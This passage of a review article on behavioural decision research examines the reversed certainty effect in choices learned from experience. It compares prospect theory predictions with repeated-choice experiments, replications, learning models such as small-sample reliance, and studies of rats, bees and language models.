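# The reversed certainty effect in choices learned from experience

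## The certainty effect and the ways of studying choice from experience

People who read a description of two gambles favour the safer one more strongly when its payoff is certain, a tendency called the certainty effect. Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, reported the opposite in people who were given no description and learned the payoffs by choosing repeatedly and seeing what they earned. These participants chose the safer option less often when its payoff was certain, a pattern now called the reversed certainty effect.

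The certainty effect is among the best-known evidence that people's choices violate expected utility theory. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it central to prospect theory, which they proposed in 1979. If the effect reverses when only the way people learn about the payoffs changes, it is unclear whether prospect theory describes how people treat risk or only how they treat stated probabilities.

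### Two pairs of gambles

Much of the evidence comes from two pairs of options. In the certain pair, a person chooses between 3 for sure and a gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The scaled-down pair divides the winning probabilities by four, so the choice is between 3 with probability 0.25 and 4 with probability 0.2, and either option can pay nothing. Two choices related in this way are called common ratio problems. The option with the 4 has a slightly higher average payoff in both pairs (3.2 against 3, and 0.8 against 0.75).

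Under expected utility theory, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products and takes the option with the larger sum. Write *u* for utility and set the utility of nothing at zero. For someone who prefers the sure 3, the upper line below holds, and multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives the lower one:

u(3) > 0.8 × u(4)

0.25 × u(3) > 0.2 × u(4)

The lower line is a preference for the safer option in the scaled-down pair. The argument holds whatever the shape of *u*, so a person may be cautious or bold, as long as they are equally so in both pairs. The algebra relies on the independence axiom, the principle that whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. The scaled-down pair can be pictured as a draw that gives the person nothing three times in four and otherwise leads to the certain pair. The three-in-four chance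 of winning nothing is the same whichever option the person picks, so it gives them no reason to switch.

Many people still switch their preference between the two problems. In their 1979 paper, *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky gave both problems to 95 respondents, with hypothetical payoffs of 3,000 and 4,000 Israeli pounds. Eighty percent preferred the sure 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but only 35 percent preferred a 25 percent chance of 3,000 to a 20 percent chance of 4,000.

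The French economist Maurice Allais gave an older and more famous demonstration in 1953, with a different structure. His first choice was between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. His second was between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. People tend to take the sure million in the first choice and the chance at $5 million in the second. Both options in the first choice include an 89 percent chance of $1 million, the common consequence, and the second choice replaces that $1 million with nothing. Common ratio problems instead shrink all the winning probabilities by the same factor. Both patterns violate independence, and researchers often call either one the certainty effect, but Barron and Erev tested the common ratio form.

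### How prospect theory produces the effect

Prospect theory still multiplies and adds, but it first uses a value function *v* to turn each gain or loss into a subjective value, and a probability weighting function *w* to turn each stated probability into a decision weight. A gamble that pays *x* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise is then worth *w*(*p*) × *v*(*x*). Researchers infer decision weights from people's choices, and these weights can differ from what people believe the probabilities to be. Someone may know that a chance is 20 percent and still choose as if it counted for more.

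Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted specific formulas to the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who compared gambles with sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. For gains the formulas are

v(x) = x^α

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and the median estimates were α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61. The exponent below 1 makes each extra unit of money worth a little less than the one before. The weighting curve is steep near 0 and near 1 and flatter between them, so that small probabilities get more weight than they should and moderate and large ones get less. Putting the two pairs of gambles through these formulas gives the following figures.

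| Option | Weight of winning | Value of the prize | Worth of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for sure | 1 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 4 with probability 0.8 | 0.607 | 3.39 | 2.06 |
| 3 with probability 0.25 | 0.291 | 2.63 | 0.76 |
| 4 with probability 0.2 | 0.261 | 3.39 | 0.88 |

The sure 3 is valued well above the gamble on 4, but in the scaled-down pair the safer option is valued below the riskier one. This switch comes from the probability weights, not the value function. If the true probabilities replaced the weights, the gamble on 4 would be worth 2.71 and the sure 3 would be worth 2.63, so a person would choose the riskier option in both pairs. Lowering the probability from 1 to 0.8 reduces the weight by 39 percent, while lowering it from 0.25 to 0.2, which is also a drop of one fifth, reduces the weight by only about 10 percent.

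Nearly all of that change comes from the loss of certainty. Halving the probabilities in the certain pair gives a choice between 3 with probability 0.5 and 4 with probability 0.4. With these parameters, the gamble on 4 already has the higher worth, and its weight is only 12 percent below that of the safer option. Equivalently, in the certain pair the formula gives the gamble's one-in-five chance of failure a weight of 0.39, almost twice its probability.

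These numbers illustrate the theory and are not a forecast for payoffs of 3 and 4. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from prizes of up to $400 and offered them as a compact summary of noisy data. Applying the parameters to small payoffs relies on a property of power functions, which is that multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the preference unchanged. This held approximately in their data. They paid participants a flat $25 whatever they chose, but noted that other experiments had produced the common ratio effect both with and without real money at stake. That finding matters for the comparison with learning experiments, which usually pay real but small sums.

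### Limits of the effect in described choices

Certainty explains only part of what is called the certainty effect. Dividing every chance of a prize in Allais's problems by two or by ten removes the sure payoff but keeps the common consequence structure. Two groups of 203 students worked through such versions, adjusting the top prize until the two gambles in a pair seemed equally good. The Allais pattern weakened but did not disappear, and the flat middle of the weighting curve is unlikely to explain what remained. Reducing the prizes did not weaken the pattern, which was about as strong with a middle prize of $5 or $25 as with one of $25,000.

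The common ratio effect also depends on which gambles an experimenter picks. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) examined 143 designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 observations. They found the effect more often when the scaled-down probabilities were a small fraction of the original ones and when the middle payoff was close to the highest. The problems with payoffs of 3 and 4 probably favour the effect, because their probabilities are cut to a quarter and the middle payoff is three-quarters of the highest.

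Some described problems produce a reverse common ratio effect, in which people gamble when the alternative is certain but choose the safer option once the probabilities shrink. Allais's form of the certainty effect can also reverse. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko found this likely when the risky gambles split their probability equally between the lowest and highest outcomes. These reversals have almost the same name as Barron and Erev's, but they came from changing the gambles, and participants still read every probability. Barron and Erev kept to gambles on which readers show the ordinary certainty effect and had participants learn about them from experience instead.

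### Three ways to learn a gamble

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, supplied the terms for that change. In a decision from description, people choose after reading the possible outcomes and their probabilities. In a decision from experience, they choose after observing outcomes, without being told the probabilities. Research on human risk taking had dealt almost entirely with decisions from description. Hertwig and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 226 choice situations, each offering a sure amount or a two-outcome gamble with the same average payoff, and all were decisions from description.

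In the standard setup for studying choice from experience, a participant sees two buttons on a computer screen, one for each option. Clicking a button produces a random draw from that option's payoffs. Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, distinguish three designs that use this setup.

With partial feedback, the design Barron and Erev used, every click counts towards earnings, and participants see only the payoff of the button they clicked. In the certain pair, one button always shows 3, while the other shows mostly 4s with an occasional 0. Participants can learn about a button only by clicking it, which may cost them money. Researchers call this a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. A person who hits an early run of zeros may abandon a button and never learn that it was the better one.

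With full feedback, every click still counts, but the screen also shows what the other button would have paid. Someone who has settled on the sure 3 keeps seeing the 4s and 0s they would have received from the other button, so they can learn about it without giving up the 3.

In the sampling paradigm, participants explore the options before choosing between them. They click either button as often as they like, in any order, and these draws do not affect their earnings. They then make one choice that counts. Most people draw only a small sample. Hertwig and Erev report that the median number of draws per problem was typically between 11 and 19 across studies, so the frequencies a person observes can differ noticeably from the true probabilities.

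Participants in these designs are never told that a payoff is certain. They see a button that has paid 3 every time so far and have to judge what that means. In the described problem, the words "for sure" are part of the text, and this difference is a reason to be careful about using the word "certain" for both kinds of experiment.

The sampling paradigm also separates the effect of experience from the effect of repeated choice, because people learn from outcomes but make only one choice that counts. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents read probabilities and chose once, while Barron and Erev's participants learned from outcomes and chose hundreds of times, so either change might have produced the difference in results. There was some reason to suspect repeated choice, since earlier experiments had indicated that the common ratio effect goes away when people choose for many plays of a gamble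 at once. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* reports that conclusion and then contests it.

### The description–experience gap

In all three designs, choices from experience differ systematically from the choices other people make from a description of the same gambles, a difference called the description–experience gap. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020) define it as a tendency to act as if one's preferences over risks depended on where the information came from.

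The difference shows most clearly with rare events. Hertwig and Erev compare the designs on six problems, each a choice between a sure payoff and a gamble with one unlikely outcome (probability 0.1 or less). People who learned from experience tended to gamble when the unlikely outcome was the bad one and to take the sure payoff when it was the good one. People who read descriptions did the reverse. Researchers call the pattern in experience underweighting of rare events, meaning that people choose as if an unlikely outcome were less likely than it is, whatever they believe about its probability. In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev likens it to believing that "it won't happen to me".

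The gap between choices from description and choices from experience is larger when one option is safe. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, report meta-analytic averages for how far choices shift in the direction implied by underweighting rare events. In the sampling paradigm, the average shift is 18.7 percentage points when one option is risky and the other is safe, and 7 points when both are risky. With partial feedback, the average shifts are 22.7 and 7.9 points, respectively.

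A gap of this kind compares readers with learners on the same pair of gambles, while the reversed certainty effect compares the learners' own choices across the certain pair and the scaled-down pair. The gap can therefore occur without the reversal. Suppose that learners took the sure 3 in 60 percent of choices and the 25 percent chance of 3 in 50 percent. They would differ from Kahneman and Tversky's respondents by 20 points on the first pair and 15 on the second, but they would still show an ordinary, though weaker, certainty effect. Barron and Erev's participants did show the reversal. According to the figures in *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"* (Blavatskyy, 2003), they took the safer option in 37 percent of choices when it paid 3 for sure, and in 49 percent when it had a 25 percent chance of paying 3.

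## Repeated choices with feedback: the 2003 experiments and their replications

Barron and Erev's participants chose between two unmarked keys 400 times in each problem, with partial feedback and very little money at stake on each press. Fujikawa and Oda (2004) explain in *Bayesian Updating in Experiment* that Barron and Erev used this setup to study small decisions, such as a driver's choices of route and speed, which people make repeatedly and with little thought even though the consequences add up.

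They expected experience to help people maximize average earnings, which means choosing the riskier key in both the certain pair and the scaled-down pair. The 48 participants took the gamble on 4 in 63 percent of choices when the alternative was a sure 3, and in 51 percent in the scaled-down pair. Among Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, the corresponding figures were 20 and 65 percent. Experience thus brought choices closer to maximization in the certain pair but unexpectedly moved them further from it in the scaled-down pair.

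A share of 51 percent is also roughly what random choice would produce, and the better key in the scaled-down pair is hard to identify because the average payoffs differ by only 0.05 per press. After 200 presses of each key, the better one would have earned more in fewer than two cases out of three. In the pair with the sure 3, the gamble would be ahead about 95 percent of the time after the same number of presses. Some of the difference in choices between the two pairs may therefore reflect how hard the scaled-down pair is to learn. Participants did find the better key when the difference was plain, choosing a sure 4 over a sure 3 in 90 percent of trials, according to Fujikawa and Oda's table.

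### The other gambles in the 2003 study

The reversal does not extend to every common ratio problem. One further pair offered 3 for sure or 32 with probability 0.1, and its scaled-down version offered 3 with probability 0.25 or 32 with probability 0.025. The long shot has the higher average payoff both times. By Blavatskyy's figures, participants nevertheless chose the safer option in 72 percent of choices in the first problem and 70 percent in the second. (Fujikawa and Oda's table implies 76 percent for the first.)

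Prospect theory gets both of these problems wrong. Tversky and Kahneman's formulas and median estimates give the long shot a value of 3.93 and the sure 3 a value of 2.63. In the scaled-down version the values are 1.93 and 0.76, so the theory predicts that people will choose the long shot in both problems. The learners mostly refused it in both, and certainty made almost no difference to their choices. This counts against the idea that people who learn from experience simply dislike a sure payoff, because they kept it when the gamble usually paid nothing and rejected it when the gamble usually paid more.

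In two problems, the sure option and the gamble had the same average payoff. Participants chose a 90 percent chance of winning 10 over a sure gain of 9 in 56 percent of choices. When the same amounts were losses, they gambled in only 37 percent of choices. People who read descriptions of the options tend to do the opposite when the gamble's outcome is likely, taking the sure gain but gambling on losses. Participants gambled more on losses when the large loss was rare. Given a sure loss of 3 or a 10 percent chance of losing 32, they gambled in 60 percent of choices, although the gamble lost slightly more on average.

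Learning from feedback did not reverse every tendency known from described choices. Barron and Erev still found loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They tested it with a simplified version of a 1997 investment experiment by Richard Thaler, Tversky, Kahneman and Alan Schwartz. Erev, Ert and Yechiam (2008) describe the original in *Loss Aversion, Diminishing Sensitivity, and the Effect of Experience on Repeated Decisions*. Its participants learned from feedback about a bond and a stock with a much higher but more variable return, and they put about 60 percent of their money in the bond. When Thaler and colleagues added a constant to every payoff so that no one could lose, the stock became more popular. In Barron and Erev's version, removing the losses raised the share of risky choices from 30 to 51 percent.

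### An independent replication that found no reversal

Fujikawa and Oda ran the same two problems in Japan, with less clear-cut results. In their first experiment, participants knew nothing about the payoffs in advance, as in the 2003 study. In two further experiments, at Kyoto Sangyo University, participants first saw two possible sets of payoffs and knew that one was real, but not which. They each made 400 choices per problem and earned 0.6 yen per point.

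| What participants knew at the start | People | Safer option chosen, certain pair | Safer option chosen, scaled-down pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 | 52% | 45% |
| Two possible sets, the less generous one real | 33 | 44% | 24% |
| Two possible sets, the more generous one real | 33 | 46% | 50% |

The first row, the closest to a direct replication, shows an ordinary certainty effect of 7 points, weaker than the one in described choices. Only the last row shows a reversed effect, and only by 4 points. Fujikawa and Oda suggest that the reversed effect might be present in both of their later experiments because participants there gambled more than half the time against the sure 3, but a reversal requires them to gamble more often against the sure 3 than in the scaled-down pair.

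The result in the middle row is fairly easy to explain because participants could work out the better option before the first press. They knew that the chance of winning 4 in the scaled-down problem was either 0.3 or 0.2, against a 0.25 chance of winning 3, and the 4 has the higher average payoff in both cases. In the last row, the chance of winning 4 was either 0.2 or 0.1. The 3 would have been the better choice at 0.1, so participants couldn't tell from the hint which option was better.

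The first row is harder to dismiss, though its participants seem to have learned less than Barron and Erev's. Offered a sure 4 or a sure 3, they took the 4 only 72 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent in the 2003 study. Pressing the wrong key that often, whether from inattention or continued exploration, moves choices closer to an even split in every problem, which shrinks a reversal but does not change its direction.

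Chance may account for some of the disagreement. These averages are less precise than the hundreds of choices per person suggest, because people differ widely. In the certain pair, one of Fujikawa and Oda's participants gambled 389 times out of 400 and another gambled once. If individual shares have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is about 4 points for the average of 48 people and about 6 points for the difference between two separate groups of that size. A 12-point reversal is then about twice its standard error, which is some evidence of a real effect, but a study of this size could fail to detect it.

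### Is repetition enough?

Barron and Erev's participants chose many times, which could affect their choices even without any learning. Over 100 plays of the certain pair, the sure option pays 300, and the gamble has about an 87 percent chance of paying more. Over 100 plays of the scaled-down pair, the riskier option has only about a 59 percent chance of paying more than the safer one. Someone who knew the probabilities and wanted the option more likely to pay more in total would therefore have a stronger reason to take the risk in the certain pair than in the scaled-down pair, which is the same direction as the reversed effect.

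Barron and Erev tested for this in their fifth study, which used only described gambles. Some participants chose between gambles that would be played once, and others between gambles that would be played 100 times. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, by Michael DeKay and colleagues, reports the individual data, which Barron supplied. With a single play, 33 percent of people showed the certainty pattern, taking the sure payoff in one problem and the riskier option in the other, and 7 percent showed the reverse. With 100 plays, the figures were 10 and 24 percent. The certainty effect went from 26 points in the usual direction to 14 points in the opposite direction, though the 14-point reversal just missed statistical significance. It was about as large as the reversal among the learners, even though no one in this study had experienced an outcome.

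But the resemblance is only partial. Most of the change in the fifth study came from the scaled-down problem, where far fewer people took the riskier option when their choice applied to 100 plays. The learners departed more from Kahneman and Tversky's figures in the pair with a certain option, where gambling rose from 20 to 63 percent.

Gideon Keren and Willem Wagenaar had already reported in 1987 that the effect vanished when a choice applied to ten plays, using a 99 percent chance in place of a sure payoff. Keren found the same in 1991 with only five plays. In their data, more people chose the riskier option in the high-probability problem when the choice applied to multiple plays, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

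DeKay and colleagues then ran seven studies with 2,391 people and found a much more persistent effect, which multiple plays weakened but did not eliminate or reverse. In their main problems, people chose between $60 for sure and an 80 percent chance of $100, and between a 25 percent chance of $60 and a 20 percent chance of $100. The certainty effect remained significant with multiple plays in six of the seven studies. Pooling these studies with the four earlier ones, the researchers estimated that for a single play, the odds of taking the riskier option were about 7.3 times as high in the scaled-down problem as in the problem with the sure $60. For multiple plays, they were about 3 times as high.

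Even telling participants the likely long-run totals had little effect. In one study with real payments, the researchers told participants that 100 plays of the sure option would pay 600 cents and that 100 plays of the gamble would pay about 800, with a 90 percent chance of a total between 730 and 860. Twenty-six of the 45 people in that condition still chose the sure 600 cents.

These experiments also differ from Barron and Erev's main ones in that they used multiple-play decisions, where a person makes one choice that applies to every play, rather than repeated play, where a person chooses each time and can switch. DeKay and colleagues note that people do not naturally add up possible outcomes over a series of separate choices, so calculations of long-run outcomes probably influenced Barron and Erev's participants even less. Repetition may contribute to the reversal, but on this evidence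 it is unlikely to cause it alone.

### Description and feedback together

A more direct test gives everyone a full description of the gambles and varies only whether they see the outcomes of their choices. Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer reported such a test in *Feedback Produces Divergence From Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice* (2008). People who received feedback gave small probabilities less weight than those who did not. Both groups chose repeatedly, so repetition cannot explain the difference. In 2011, Tomás Lejarraga and Cleotilde Gonzalez reported that people with both a description and feedback chose much like people with feedback alone.

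Erev and colleagues (2017) tracked how such choices change, and their data include both common ratio problems. Participants read the probabilities and chose 25 times in each problem. They saw no outcomes for the first five trials and then saw the payoffs of both options. The shares below come from their results table, *The Thirty Problems Studied in Experiment 1*.

| Trials | Feedback | Safer option chosen, certain pair | Safer option chosen, scaled-down pair |
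|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | None | 58% | 39% |
| 6–10 | Both payoffs | 43% | 38% |
| 11–15 | Both payoffs | 43% | 38% |
| 16–20 | Both payoffs | 40% | 36% |
| 21–25 | Both payoffs | 35% | 38% |

People began with an ordinary certainty effect of 19 points, which disappeared by the last five trials. The remaining difference of 3 points is in the reversed direction but too small to support a conclusion. Nearly all the change occurred in the pair with a certain option, although everyone could still read that the payoff of 3 was sure. Choices in the same problems with losses changed in a similar way. At first, people chose an 80 percent chance of losing 4 over a sure loss of 3 in 49 percent of choices, and this fell to 36 percent. In the scaled-down version, the share of risky choices rose only slightly, from 38 to 41 percent.

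Most of the change in the certain pair for gains came in the first five trials with feedback, so it may not reflect learning. The trials without feedback always came first, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of seeing outcomes from the effect of choosing again. Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, which reports seven experiments with 540 people. In the six online experiments, participants made ten choices in each described problem with feedback and ten without, in a random order. In some experiments they knew before each set of ten whether they would see outcomes, and in others they found out from the first trial.

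Feedback made people take more risks whether or not the risky option had the higher average payoff, so it did not improve their choices. When participants knew in advance that they would get feedback, the increase usually appeared on the first choice, before they had seen any outcome. Nasioulas and colleagues attribute the increase to curiosity when people see only the payoff of the option they choose, since a sure payoff reveals nothing new. When people see both payoffs, the researchers favour anticipated regret as the explanation, because someone who chooses the safe option may see that the gamble would have paid more.

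Their regret account fits the two common ratio problems well. Under this account, feedback favours whichever option is more likely to give the better outcome on a given trial. The gamble beats the sure 3 on 80 percent of trials, so feedback should favour the gamble. In the scaled-down pair, with independent draws, each option beats the other on 20 percent of trials, so feedback should change little. A general appetite for risk would have raised gambling in both problems, but that did not happen in the 2017 data.

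These experiments are weaker evidence about choices between unmarked keys. Nasioulas and colleagues' participants were less likely to repeat a risky choice after it had paid off than after it had paid nothing, especially when wins were rare. The researchers compare this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a win makes another win less likely on the next independent draw. They suggest that knowing the stated odds may have kept people from learning from outcomes. Barron and Erev's participants had no stated odds, so they had to press a key to find out that it usually paid more.

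## What could produce the reversal: learning models and tests on people, bees and rats

Barron and Erev attributed their results to a tendency to rely on recent outcomes. The gamble on 4 usually paid off the last time a person tried it, so someone who goes by the latest results will usually think it better than a sure 3. A standard formula for this kind of learning keeps one running value for each option and updates it after every payoff:

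new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × latest payoff

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 only the last payoff counts. After a long run of 4s, a single 0 pushes the gamble's value below 3 if α is above 0.25.

Extreme recency doesn't produce the reversal with partial feedback, however. Suppose a person goes by the last payoff seen from each key, but presses a key at random one time in five. After a 0 they leave the gamble, and its value stays at 0 until a random press wins. This person would gamble about 35 percent of the time against the sure 3 and take the riskier option about 49 percent of the time in the scaled-down pair, which is an ordinary certainty effect. With full feedback they would see the 4s they were missing and soon come back, and the figures would be 74 and 50 percent. If recency explains the 2003 results, it has to be milder than this, or people have to keep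 some memory of older outcomes.

Erev and others later switched to a different hypothesis, reliance on small samples. This is the idea that people remember many past outcomes but base each choice on only a few. Those few can come from any point in their experience, so one recent 0 doesn't necessarily stop a person from choosing the gamble.

### What a few remembered outcomes predict

The hypothesis is easy to work through for the two common ratio problems if we assume that a person recalls the same number of outcomes from each option, picks the option with the higher average, and chooses at random when the averages are equal.

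| Outcomes recalled per option | Gamble on 4 chosen, certain pair | Riskier option chosen, scaled-down pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 52% |
| 3 | 51% | 53% |
| 4 | 61% | 54% |
| 5 | 74% | 54% |

If the person recalls one outcome from each option, the gamble wins whenever its recalled outcome is a 4. In the scaled-down pair, each option beats the other 20 percent of the time, and both recalled outcomes are 0 the remaining 60 percent of the time. Averaged over samples of one to four outcomes per option, the predicted rates of choosing the option that can pay 4 are about 64 percent in the first pair and 52 percent in the scaled-down pair, close to the 63 and 51 percent that Barron and Erev observed.

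The reversal disappears when people use three outcomes. Two 4s and a 0 average only 2.67, so the gamble beats the sure 3 only if all three outcomes are 4s, which happens 51 percent of the time. With four outcomes, three 4s and a 0 tie with the sure 3, and with five, the gamble still wins if only one outcome is a 0. The prediction depends on how many outcomes people use, and the good fit above comes from assuming that samples of one, two, three and four are equally common, which nobody measured. A group that mostly used three outcomes would show a slight certainty effect in the ordinary direction, which is roughly what Fujikawa and Oda found in their first experiment. Since the account can fit both results by changing the sample size, it needs independent evidence of how many outcomes people use.

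The other 2003 problems provide a partial check. With the same mix of sample sizes, the calculation predicts that people will choose a 10 percent chance of 32 over a sure 3 about 23 percent of the time, and they did so 28 percent of the time. For the scaled-down long shot, the predicted and observed shares were both about 30 percent. The calculation is less accurate for a 90 percent chance of 10 against a sure 9, where it predicts that people will choose the gamble 77 percent of the time but they chose it only 56 percent of the time.

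The long shots are also evidence against the explanation that people favour the option with the higher average payoff, and favour it more strongly when the difference is bigger. The difference is bigger in the certain pair, so this tendency would produce a reversal without any reliance on small samples. But the long shots have higher average payoffs than the safer options by exactly the same amounts as the gambles on 4, and participants mostly refused the long shots.

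### Choosing whatever usually wins

Blavatskyy argued that the 2003 results could be explained without a learning model. He proposed that people prefer the option more likely to give the higher payoff on a single draw, whatever the size of the difference. This rule correctly predicted the majority choice in the problems with discrete payoffs. In the scaled-down pair of 3 and 4, where the rule implies indifference, participants split 51 to 49.

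Taken literally, the rule implies that everyone always chooses the gamble over the sure 3. A softer version is probability matching, in which people choose each option as often as it gives the better payoff. For these problems, matching is equivalent to recalling one outcome from each option. It overstates the bias, predicting shares of 80 percent for the gamble on 4 and 90 percent for the gamble on 10, compared with observed shares of 63 and 56 percent.

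Blavatskyy suggested that weak majorities might come from exploration, but it probably accounts for only part of the shortfall. When the 2003 participants chose between a sure 4 and a sure 3, they made errors 10 percent of the time, as they would if they pressed at random one time in five. That much random pressing would lower the rule's prediction for the certain pair from 100 to 90 percent, and matching's from 80 to 74 percent, though people may explore more when payoffs vary.

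The rule also leaves out the size of the payoffs. It favours a sure 3 over a 40 percent chance of 100, though few people would keep choosing the 3 for long. Someone who recalled two outcomes from each option would take the gamble 64 percent of the time, because a single win raises its average well above 3.

A model called I-SAW, short for inertia, sampling and weighting, builds exploration and a longer memory into the small-sample idea. Iris Nevo and Erev described it in 2012. On each trial a person may explore, repeat the previous choice (inertia), or take the option with the higher estimated value, where

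estimated value = (1 − w) × average of a small sample + w × average of all past payoffs

The weight *w* and the size of the sample differ between people. Inertia is strongest when recent outcomes have been unsurprising.

Even a small *w* matters when the small samples tie. In the certain pair, someone who recalls three 4s and a 0 has no preference based on that sample alone, but the gamble's overall average should be near 3.2 after many presses, which favours gambling. If overall averages settled all such ties correctly, the share choosing the gamble after recalling four outcomes would rise from 61 to 82 percent. In the scaled-down pair, the most common tie is between two samples containing only zeros, and the overall averages are too close to guide the choice reliably. Adding long-run memory can therefore increase gambling more in the certain pair than in the scaled-down pair and preserve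 the reversal.

### Recent outcomes or remembered ones

Recency and small samples predict similar average choices but different choices immediately after an outcome. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022) compared the two in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, using the choices of 246 online participants. In each of two or three conditions, participants chose 100 times among a safer option and two options with a small chance of losing 20 points, and they saw all three payoffs each time. Mikhail Spektor and Dirk Wulff had already analysed the same data with the updating formula above. They concluded that about 32 percent of participants were extremely short-sighted, with learning rates of 0.85 or more, while the rest gave recent outcomes little extra weight.

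Erev and colleagues kept Spektor and Wulff's choice rule and replaced only the running value with the average of a few randomly drawn past trials. They fitted both models to each person's choices in some conditions and predicted the same person's choices in another. The sampling model predicted choices better for 64 percent of participants. It also predicted the effect of the last outcome much more accurately. People were typically 16 percentage points more likely to choose an option if it had just given the best payoff, but the running-value model predicted 41.

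Neither model predicted inertia well. In two of the groups, people repeated their previous choice about 80 percent of the time, whereas the models predicted between 53 and 71 percent. Erev and colleagues say that a model that draws past trials at random approximates the data but does not necessarily describe how people think.

Evidence suggests that the sampling isn't random. After a rare event, people behave for a few trials as if it had become less likely, then gradually as if it had become more likely, before the influence fades. Ori Plonsky, Kinneret Teodorescu and Erev reported this pattern, called the wavy recency effect, in 2015. They proposed that people look for patterns and rely on past trials that followed a similar sequence of outcomes. Few trials follow a rare event, and in most of them the event does not happen again, so a person who relies only on those trials will expect it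 less. If this is right, people in the certain pair may go back to the gamble soon after a 0 because a 0 has seldom come twice in a row.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found the wave again in people but not in two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini-1.5 Flash. In one task, people and models chose between nothing and a gamble that gained 1 point nine times in ten and otherwise lost 10. People gambled in 71 percent of trials and the models in 74 to 90 percent, so both underweighted the rare loss. But the models mostly avoided the gamble right after a loss and returned to it a trial later, while people were most willing to gamble three trials after a loss. Average choice rates therefore don't identify the process that produced them. Other language models may be much less affected by learning from outcomes. Ge, Zhang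 and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models either stated probabilities or a list of past outcomes, and found that this made only a modest difference in reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Neither study tested the reversed certainty effect itself.

### Rats, bees and clouds of dots

Rats can't read probabilities, so they can only decide from experience, yet they showed the ordinary certainty effect well before Barron and Erev's study. Battalio, Kagel and MacDonald (1990), in *Tests of 'fanning out' of indifference curves*, recall their 1985 finding that rats choosing between food rewards violated independence in the same way as people in Allais's problems. Their 1990 experiments extended this finding to losses, in rats and in people who could lose real money. MacDonald, Kagel and Battalio (1991), in *Animals' Choices Over Uncertain Outcomes*, adapted the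 common ratio problems for rats and again found clear and systematic violations in the usual direction.

This is a problem for any theory in which learning from experience is enough to reverse the effect. Shafir, Reich and colleagues (2008), in *Perceptual accuracy and conflicting effects of certainty on risk-taking behaviour*, proposed that the difference depends on how easily the learner can tell the rewards apart. A person who sees a 3 or a 4 on a screen cannot confuse them, but an animal has to judge two similar amounts of food. If it cannot tell which is larger, the gamble loses its only advantage, which is the larger reward.

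The one-outcome calculation illustrates how this could work if the learner can tell a win from nothing but cannot tell 3 from 4. In the certain pair, a recalled 4 only ties with the sure 3, so the gamble's share falls from 80 to 40 percent. In the scaled-down pair, the two options rarely win together, so the riskier option's share falls only from 50 to 47.5 percent. The result is an ordinary certainty effect. It is larger with two recalled outcomes, when the riskier option's share is 32 percent in the certain pair and about 46 percent in the scaled-down pair.

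At least in this simple version, the confusion has to be severe to remove the reversal. If the learner recognized the 4 as larger only one time in five and otherwise treated the two as equal, the shares would be the same in both problems. If it recognized the 4 as larger any more often, the reversal would return.

Shafir and colleagues tested the idea by varying how hard the rewards were to distinguish. According to Newswise's *decision making risk taking similar in bees and humans*, 50 students each made 400 choices in the certain pair, using two unmarked buttons. They tended to gamble when the payoffs appeared as numerals or as clouds of 30 and 60 dots. With clouds of 30 and 40 dots, which are hard to tell apart at a glance, they chose the safe button more often. Comparing the numerals with the 30 and 40 dots is most informative, because the displayed amounts have the same ratio in both.

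The honeybees chose between two smells in 32 trials and received small drops of sugar solution. In the first experiment, the risky smell offered a 10 percent solution and the safe one a 5 percent solution. In the second, the concentrations were 6.7 and 5 percent, about the same ratio as 4 to 3, and in the third both were 6.7 percent. The bees tended to choose the risky smell only in the first experiment.

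Raising the concentration to 10 percent also made the gamble more valuable. If the risky smell paid off 80 percent of the time, as the students' gamble did, its average concentration was 8 percent in the first experiment and about 5.4 percent in the second, against 5 percent for the safe smell both times. This may partly explain why the bees were more willing to gamble in the first experiment. In the third experiment the gamble was worse than the safe option, which is enough to explain why the bees avoided it. The stronger evidence is that Shafir and colleagues produced both the certainty effect and its reversal, because a more valuable risky reward should also make the riskier option more attractive in the scaled-down problem.

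They fitted these results with a simple model of matching behaviour, similar to the one-outcome calculation. They cautioned that this mechanism is probably different from the one behind the certainty effect in described gambles, where people can read that 4 is more than 3 and still take the sure 3. Poor discrimination in the rats has only been inferred from the later experiments with other species.

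### Gambles without a rare outcome

Small samples and matching both explain the extra gambling in the certain pair by how rarely the 0 occurs, so neither explanation should apply to a gamble whose two outcomes are equally likely. Ludvig and Spetch (2011) tested such gambles in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*. Their participants chose between coloured doors, one giving a sure gain of 20 points and another giving 0 or 40 with equal probability. Two more doors offered the same amounts as losses. The same people also chose between written versions of these options, without feedback.

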